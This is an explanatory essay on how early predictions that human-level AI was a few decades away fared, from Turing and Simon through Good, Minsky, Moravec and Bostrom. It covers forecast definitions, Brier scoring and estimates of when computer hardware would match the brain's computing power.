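# Early Predictions That Human-Level AI Was About Thirty Years Away, and How They Fared

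## What the forecasts said and how a forecast of a date is judged

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, mathematicians and writers have predicted when a machine will be as intelligent as a person, and very often the date has been a few decades away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated forecasts and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead, among experts and non-experts alike. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked whether people today should adjust their own views to correct for patterns in the earlier predictions. Answering that question first requires establishing what each forecaster claimed and what would make the claim right or wrong.

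The best-known series of forecasts starts with the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he expected that in about fifty years a computer could imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". (The wording of both comes from a teaching page, *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*.) The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. In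 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long held that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

### The events they forecast

These people did not all forecast the same thing. Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work a person can do. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, uses a similar definition and lists questions it leaves open, including those of cost and quality. If a machine can do everything a person does but costs ten billion dollars a year to run, some would call it human-level already, and others would wait until it is as cheap as a worker. If machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a tiny price, it is similarly unclear whether they have reached the human level at cutting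 hair.

Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it meant that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, trace the term to an earlier survey, in which a machine only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine might meet that much lower standard years earlier.

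Superhuman intelligence is intelligence well beyond that of any person. Good's ultraintelligent machine meets this description, since he defined it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He also gave a reason to expect it soon after human-level AI. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at everything could design better machines, which could design better ones again. AI Impacts adds that the first human-level system will probably be superhuman in many respects anyway, because a machine at least as good as a person at every skill will be far better at some of them. This narrows the gap between human-level AI and Good's machine but doesn't close it, because his definition requires the machine to be far better at every intellectual activity.

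*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the Singularity as the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. Kurzweil uses the same word for a later and broader change, which he dates to 2045. A date for "the Singularity" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition is being used.

The Turing test is the narrowest of these targets. A judge converses by text with a person and a machine and must say which is which. Since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, a machine can meet Turing's limit of 70% correct with much less than perfect imitation. Five minutes of conversation also will not show whether a machine can run a laboratory or keep a company's accounts for a year. And a machine that thinks could still fail the test, as Turing admitted. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his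 slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think so differently from a person that it loses the game. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well.

Alongside his forecast about the game, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This second forecast is about how educated people use words, so it could turn out true or false whether or not machines pass the test.

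The same events can make a forecast right or wrong, depending on its target. Suppose that in 2035 a program fools most judges in typed conversation and can do any intellectual job, but costs ten times a worker's wage and is no better than people at designing computers. A forecast of a passed Turing test by 2035 would be right, and a forecast of human-level AI by then would be right only if cost does not matter. A forecast of HLMI, as the 2016 and 2022 surveys defined it, would be wrong because the program is not cheaper than workers. A forecast of superhuman intelligence would also be wrong, because the program does not surpass people at designing computers.

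Forecasts made today have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, point out that a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI) and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. The scientist is predicting when the first such system will exist, and the economist when it will affect the economy, which can be much later. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and the researchers checked it, but this point is easy to verify from the definitions.) Some experts now think AGI is already here, while others think it is decades away, according to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*

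### Three ways of stating a date

Forecasts also differ in form. The simplest is "by year X", as in Kurzweil's forecast for 2029. Such a forecast is right if the event happens by the end of that year, even decades early.

A range of years makes a stronger claim, because the event can also come too soon. Vinge restated his thirty years in this form when he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Another example is an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted. It put hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as the brain, ten to forty years away, which is to say between 2002 and 2032. (Hardware parity is one more target that can arrive without human-level AI, since somebody still has to write the software.)

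The remaining form is a median, the year that the event is as likely to come before as after. If a forecaster's median for human-level AI is 2047 and it arrives in 2035 or 2080, the forecast has not failed, because it put half of the probability on each side of 2047. The median also does not show how sure the forecaster is. Someone who is almost certain that the event will fall between 2040 and 2055 may name the same median as someone who spreads the probability over two centuries.

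The forms of forecast are easy to confuse. Somebody who is nearly sure of human-level AI by 2029 must have an even-odds year earlier than 2029, so their forecast does not agree with a survey median of 2029. Armstrong and Sotala assigned one "median AI" date to each of their 95 forecasts. There may have been no other way to compare them, but each assignment required some judgement about what the forecaster meant.

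The forecast distance is the number of years between when a forecast is made and the date it names, which is about fifty for Turing and twenty for Simon. The deadline is the last date by which the event must have happened for the forecast to be right, so a median has no deadline in this sense. Simon's deadline was 1985. Minsky's was 1987 or 1997, depending on whether a generation means twenty or thirty years.

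A forecast's deadline works best as a calendar date, because "thirty years from now" never arrives if people keep repeating it. Vinge named specific years partly for this reason, after noting the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for the previous thirty years. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) shows the form that Open Philanthropy's staff fill in for their own forecasts. It has spaces for a percentage, a claim and a time, and its instructions are to give a date and avoid phrases such as "in 1 year".

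Most of the old forecasts need some interpretation before they can be judged. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend extracting from each text the part that events could show to be false. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is already in that form, but with a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, one has to read the whole paper to find out what would count as an Omega point. They also warn against extracting a modest claim from a forecaster one likes and an extravagant claim from one whom one dislikes. Even a small change of wording can alter a forecast. Turing said it would be *possible to programme* computers to play the imitation game to the standard he set, which Armstrong and his co-authors themselves shorten to "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". If the technical means had existed in 2000 and nobody had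 used them, Turing would have been right and the shortened version wrong.

### Why one miss is not always a refutation

Simon wrote that machines *will* be capable of any work a man can do. Read literally, this is a forecast with 100% probability, so a single miss refutes it. A forecaster who says 80% expects to be wrong one time in five, so a single miss does not contradict the forecast.

A missed deadline is still evidence, however. Suppose an optimist gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by some deadline and a sceptic gave 10%. If the deadline passes without it, the optimist had given this outcome a 10% chance and the sceptic 90%, so someone who had found them equally credible should now favour the sceptic by nine to one. If they disagreed in the same way about an unrelated event and the optimist missed again, the odds would rise to 81 to one. But forecasts of human-level AI are all about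 the same event, so if ten optimists name 1985 and are wrong, the evidence against them is much closer to that from one miss than from ten.

The usual way to score such results comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau, proposed scoring a forecast by its squared error. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for an event that has not happened by the deadline scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81.

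| Probability given | Score if the event has not happened by the deadline | Score if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

(Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and all of these numbers double.)

Because the error is squared, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". In general, someone who believes *p* and says *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

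A Brier score means little without a baseline to compare it with. In Brier's example, a forecaster scored 0.19 over ten occasions, on three of which it rained. This was good because a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (both on Brier's doubled scale). Weather forecasters can get a baseline from past rainfall, but there is no past frequency for the arrival of human-level AI. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) also found that most long-range forecasts can't be compared with a baseline method.

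A score at a single deadline also doesn't measure how near the miss was, so an arrival one year late counts the same as one a century late. This scoring favors people who always say no. Someone who gives 0% at six successive deadlines and is wrong only at the sixth averages about 0.17. That is better than the 0.25 average of someone who said 50% each time, even though the first person ruled out the event everybody was asking about.

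A Brier score requires a probability, and few of the early forecasters gave one. Muehlhauser found that people rarely attach numbers to their confidence in long-range forecasts of any kind. Good came closest with "more probable than not", but this covers everything from just over 50% to certainty, so his score for a miss could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1. Vinge's "surprised" is no easier to convert into a probability.

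Most of the forecasts on record can be judged in only three ways. A forecast was too early if its date passed without the event, too late if the event came well before the date, and otherwise it is not yet due. Short forecasts come due first, while long ones have not yet had time to fail, a gap in the record that statisticians call censoring. Simon's twenty-year forecast came due in 1985 and Turing's fifty-year forecast in about 2000, while Kurzweil's date of 2029 is still ahead.

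## 1950 to 1979: the first dated forecasts

### Turing's fifty years

Turing's forecast for the imitation game specified a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹. He measured capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so this means a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. The computer then running at Manchester had about 165,000 bits, so he expected a roughly six-thousandfold increase. By 2000 the hard disk of an ordinary home computer held several billion bytes, far more than he had specified, but nobody had written the program he predicted.

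Turing acknowledged that his forecast was a conjecture. He wrote that publishing conjectures does no harm as long as the author keeps them separate from proved facts, and that they are useful because they suggest lines of research.

In 2000, Dartmouth College held a conference on the Turing test along with that year's Loebner contest for programs designed to pass for people. Judges conversed with six programs and four people. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reports that they were right 91% of the time after five minutes, above Turing's limit of 70%. Ten more minutes raised this only to 93%. One question that worked well against the programs was what the letter M looks like upside down.

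Turing said only that it would be possible, and a contest among six programs can't show that nobody could have written a better one. But *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001), which counts his prediction as disconfirmed, also argues that AI research had no serious contender expected soon. Together, these reasons make a good case that he was wrong about 2000. Language models met his limit in experiments in the 2020s, more than twenty years late.

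Turing expected a harder version of the test to take much longer. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", as the mathematician Max Newman put it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, therefore calls it a myth that he predicted a pass around the year 2000. That is fair for the unrestricted test, but he did give "about fifty years" for the five-minute one. The radio forecast is unusual because only an early success, a pass with no questions barred before 2052, can prove it wrong.

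### Simon's forecasts of 1957 and 1960

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave an address at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about programs. The blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reproduces all four predictions.

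The chess prediction is the easiest to judge. Simon's ten years ended in November 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 11 May 1997, nearly forty years after the prediction. Hoekenga describes their six-game match in *Mind over Machine*. The predictions about theorems and music are harder to judge because the results depend on which theorems count as important and which critics judge the music.

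In 1998, a professor wrote to ask Simon for the source of the chess prediction. Simon (1998) replied that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". This is hard to accept for the chess prediction if the ten-year deadline was part of it. Perhaps he cared more about whether the event happened than when.

None of the four predictions is about human-level AI. In the same address, Simon said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that Simon gave no number of years. Muehlhauser tracked down the original sources of many early predictions to read them in context, and found that some of the famous ones were less extravagant than people suppose.

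People often date Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves its deadline from 1985 to 1980. The prediction comes from an essay on whether machines would manage corporations. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that Simon's analysis is rooted in comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the jobs where their lead over others is largest or their disadvantage smallest. Suppose one machine can replace a hundred clerks or two excavator drivers. It is better than a person at both jobs, but while machines are scarce, it makes sense to use it in the office and leave the excavator to a person. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with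 some problem-solving and some face-to-face services.

Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear whether Simon was talking about anything like HLMI. His doubt is reasonable because HLMI has to be cheaper than people at every task, and Simon thought people would remain the economical choice for many jobs. But comparative advantage only determines whether a person or a machine does a job that both could do. It doesn't weaken Simon's technical claim, which he stated without qualification and which had failed by 1980. In his history of the field, Daniel Crevier judged that intelligent machines seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than they had ten years before.

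### Why the early programs encouraged them

Simon was optimistic in 1957 because, he claimed, researchers had begun to understand heuristics, or rules of thumb, well enough to program them. People use heuristics for problems that are not well structured. A well-structured problem, such as scheduling production in a factory, can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method. Most executive decisions are not well structured. A sick-leave policy, for example, has to be written in words, and there is no formula for what makes it good.

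Simon's main example was a program that he, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written to discover proofs of mathematical theorems. Elsewhere, a computer had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another played a fair game of checkers, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music using the counterpoint of Palestrina. He warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind, but concluded that any large, fast computer could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning.

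Chess mattered because many of the first AI researchers thought it contained the essence of intelligence. In a book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled the belief that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand human thought. On that view, a strong chess program would be most of the way to a general one. They added that this belief overlooked how many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else.

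The organisers of the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth, where the field got its name, were similarly confident. They proposed that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, which included the use of language and the forming of abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues tried to reconstruct why this seemed realistic. The organisers had often succeeded by making a simple model of a complicated problem and then improving it. Computers already did mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so there was no obvious reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Researchers had not yet recognised that what people find easy is often what computers find hardest, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. (Simon came near it in 1960, when he left the excavators to people.)

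Armstrong and his co-authors think the Dartmouth plan was reasonable on the evidence of 1955 and needed only more expressions of doubt. But they raise one objection that people could have made at the time. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anybody who expected human-level AI on such machines had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Marvin Minsky considered a similar possibility at a panel discussion in 1961. He said that the IBM 704, with a larger memory, might be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it.

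### Good's four dates

I. J. Good made four dated forecasts in eleven years, which Muehlhauser collected.

| Made in | Event | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, range 1972 to 1989 | 20 (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine that people educate and then ask to design a better one | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of the century | Up to 35 |
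| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, range 1984 to 2004 | 24 (14 to 34) |

Every date in the table has passed, and nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by the last of them. Good's 1959 guess of twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", was conditional, however, on someone building the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. The range he gave ended in 1989, but the hundred years don't end until 2059.

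Good explained his thinking in 1962. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and our ancestors were human for only about a million of those years. Good inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

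The argument offers a reason to think that building a machine to match a lizard is the hard part, but no way to estimate how long that will take, and the whole forecast depends on that estimate. Good called 1978 a guess.

In the eleven years between his first forecast in 1959 and his last in 1970, Good's central date moved fifteen years later. Part of the shift may reflect his change of target, since an ultraintelligent machine is more than a useful artificial brain. But in 1959 he already expected an "explosion" as soon as a machine could design a better one, so he probably did not think the two were far apart. His range widened only slightly, from about seventeen years to twenty, which suggests he was not much less sure of the date.

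### Minsky and the quotation in *Life*

In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky made his first forecast, saying that machines "may" surpass humans in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He lived until 2016, but the word "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to refute.

By 1967 Minsky was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. His evidence was much like Simon's ten years earlier: machines that played games and learned to play them, and machines that handled abstract problems and expressions in ordinary language. A generation of twenty or thirty years would have ended in 1987 or 1997, and Minsky was describing how little had changed even before the earlier date. *Fortune* reported in 1984 that he and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, considered the commercial systems of the day to be largely twenty-year-old programming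 techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They thought significant advances still required breakthroughs in programming.

Minsky probably did not make the most extravagant forecast attributed to him. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. The article quotes Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach wrote that many other researchers he checked with thought this somewhat wishful, and that a common reply was "give us 15 years". If the quotations are real, Minsky's deadline was 1978 and the other researchers' was about 1985.

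Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found the denial reported in two histories of AI, one of which mentions a long written rebuttal, and in a later interview Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, though nobody had ever demonstrated it to him.

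Researchers embarrassed by the article had a motive to disown it, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. The article's own errors are better evidence that it is unreliable. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when according to Crevier it could barely negotiate straight corridors. A quotation from the article shouldn't count as a forecast unless something else supports it.

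Minsky's later account of what he believed in 1970 also needs some caution. He said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying this is from 1981, and Minsky's forecast in 1967 was "within a generation".

### The sceptics of the 1960s

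At the 1961 panel, the optimists McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers. When Minsky offered to bet on what the IBM 704 could do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came at all. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, and thought that computers would take over many routine decisions. But he suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components share each function, as they seem to do in the brain. Today's neural networks spread their functions in roughly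 this way, although they run on digital computers.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the fullest critique in a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that work on one AI problem after another had begun with early success and grand claims, then met unexpected difficulties and ended in disappointment, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to fade as well. Dreyfus explained that the difficulties arose because people use context to resolve ambiguous language, and recognise objects by processes that they are not conscious of and so cannot write down as rules. Armstrong and colleagues find these points remarkably accurate for their time, and correct for the right reasons.

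Dreyfus went wrong when he turned from the methods of his day to the limits of computers. He suggested that computers might be near those limits, and that nothing could be done at the time to work directly towards intelligent machines. He thought people would eventually have to consider nondigital machines. Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and they translate most texts understandably. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more generously. When Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", other parts of the report make clear that he often meant a computer programmed with the rule-based techniques of the 1960s. Read that way, he was largely right. Dreyfus did not predict when human-level AI would arrive.

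Armstrong and his co-authors think people at the time could not have known whom to believe, because by any reasonable measure the founders of the field deserved more trust in 1965 than a philosopher with no background in computing. Muehlhauser thinks that with less than fifteen hours of study, spent mostly with the optimists, he might well have been persuaded by them. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't be sure, because he knows what happened later. His strongest evidence is that the disagreement was public and that one of the most respected scientists involved took the cautious side.

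### Michie's survey and McCarthy's range

Famous quotations only show what the people quoted thought. The British AI researcher Donald Michie conducted the earliest known survey on the question in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the following results, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

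| Time until adult human level | Share of answers | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

Michie's respondents were far more cautious than Simon, who had said twenty years in 1960, or Minsky, who had said a generation in 1967. Nearly three-quarters of them expected to wait longer than twenty years, and the largest group expected to wait more than fifty. AI Impacts, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, counts 63 respondents and gives their median answer as fifty years, whereas the six public forecasts it examined from before 1980 were all for less than thirty. The median is approximate because respondents apparently had no option between twenty and fifty years.

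The survey does not prove that the famous optimists had always been in a minority, because by 1972 the field had already had some serious disappointments. In 1966, for example, an advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text was in prospect, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Some of Michie's respondents might have given much earlier dates if he had asked them in 1960. Michie also doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were, so firm beliefs and guesses count the same. Still, 63 or 67 answers to one question are better evidence of opinion in the field than a few quotations, especially if, as Muehlhauser suspects, researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

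In 1977, McCarthy told a reporter that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". He gave such a wide range because it would need conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A forecast of 1982 to 2477 was very unlikely to be wrong, but it would have been little help to anyone planning a research budget. Still, his reason for the wide range was a good one. Armstrong and colleagues similarly distinguish work that people can finish by applying enough effort, which managers can often schedule quite well, from work that depends on a new idea, which nobody knows how to schedule.

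McCarthy may have come to this view only after his own disappointment. Muehlhauser found no pre-1977 record of the wide range. According to Hans Moravec, McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

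## 1980 to 1998: dates worked out from the speed of computers

After the disappointments of the 1970s, few people put a date on human-level AI. Muehlhauser reports that the MIRI dataset, a collection of public forecasts gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The dataset is incomplete, since it lacks McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years". But a more thorough search would probably still find far fewer forecasts than the optimism of the 1960s would suggest.

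Researchers had become wary, and they had little to gain by naming a year for human-level AI. The British government had used a 1973 report by James Lighthill to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Money returned in the early 1980s, but mostly for expert systems, which imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field and don't require human-level AI. One of them, R1, configured customers' computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Older researchers also worried that the field would break its promises again. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter".

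Moravec and Waltz both worked out their dates from the growth of computing power. Waltz's essay, "The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines", appeared in the Winter 1988 issue of Daedalus, which was devoted to artificial intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala cite it as one of the better-constructed forecasts. Moravec's work had more influence. Vinge drew on it in 1993, and Kurzweil used the same approach for his growth curves.

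### Moravec's changing dates

In the 1970s Moravec was a student of McCarthy's at Stanford. McCarthy believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and lacked only the right programs. Moravec came to disagree while trying to make a robot see. Each picture from the robot's camera had about a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds just to go through every point, and hours to match two stereo views.

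Hans Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second. The computers available to him performed about 10⁶. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that engineers could close this millionfold gap in ten years by connecting about a million of the new microprocessors, at a cost of billions of dollars. Nobody tried to build such a machine, so the forecast was not disproved when 1988 passed.

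Moravec later described how his forecasts had changed, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Made in | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Humanlike performance expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10¹² | A million microprocessors, costing billions of dollars | In as little as 10 years (1988) |
| About 1980 | 10¹² | A supercomputer costing millions | In 20 years (about 2000) |
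| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 personal computer | In 40 years (2028) |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | In 40 years (2038) |

Moravec's date moved fifty years later in twenty years, a faster slip than Good's fifteen years in eleven, but he also specified a cheaper machine each time. Going from a few billion dollars to $1,000 takes about twenty-one doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. At one doubling every two years, the lower price alone would account for more than forty of the fifty years.

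### The calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and Moravec estimated that the retina processes ten such images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one of these detections. The retina's work therefore requires

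1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

He then scaled this up to the whole brain. The brain's volume is about 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 100,000 times the retina's, so he multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had scaled by the number of neurons instead, which gave 10¹³.

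Moravec then extended the price trend. The computing power available for a given price had doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, about five doublings short of hardware parity. Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade.

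But Moravec did not expect AI researchers to get these machines. Nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to do one person's work, he wrote, when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". The date that mattered was when the hardware would cost about $1,000. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he put the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS. To match the human brain, they had to become a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. They would reach that speed in 2017 if it doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. Moravec's own estimate was the 2020s.

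Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and the machine played about as well as Kasparov. These figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec called plausible. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, one-third might have seemed just as plausible, so the check does little to support his estimate.

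### How much an error in the brain estimate matters

The step from the retina to the brain is the most doubtful. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimised structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He counted the signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also thought that scaling by the number of neurons would raise Moravec's estimate, but on the counts he gave it would lower it. Moravec admitted that evolution may have packed the retina with more computation than other tissue, because sight is so important, or with less, because the retina has to be transparent.

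Even a large error of this kind moves the date relatively little, because computing power grows exponentially. If the brain needs *k* times as much computing power as Moravec thought, computers match it log₂ *k* doublings later.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
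| 100 | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |

If the estimate of the brain's computing power is too high, parity comes earlier by the same amount. An error in the growth rate can shift the date further. The twenty doublings that a personal computer needed after 1997 would take twenty years at the fastest of these rates and forty at the slowest, a difference of twenty years. A thousandfold underestimate of the brain's power would delay parity by ten years at the fastest rate and twenty at the slowest.

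### Bostrom's range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a range for the brain's computing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as the lower end. For the upper end, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second, each containing about 5 bits. Multiplying these figures gives about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

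Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer in December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether power doubled every 12 or 18 months. Leading AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same power.

Bostrom made a separate estimate for the software. He guessed that in about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them, though he called this "a wild guess". He had some evidence that there might not be too much to copy. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. If one region can learn another's job, the brain may depend on a few general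 learning rules, and programmers would not need a separate design for every ability.

His paper outlined a case for superhuman intelligence by about 2033. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant only that such a case existed, and that he put the probability below 50%.

### When the hardware arrived

The forecasts for supercomputers were good. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. By 2004 Virginia Tech had exceeded that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, above Moravec's later figure and within Bostrom's window of 2004 to 2008. IBM's Summit passed Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷ in 2018, also within the years he gave.

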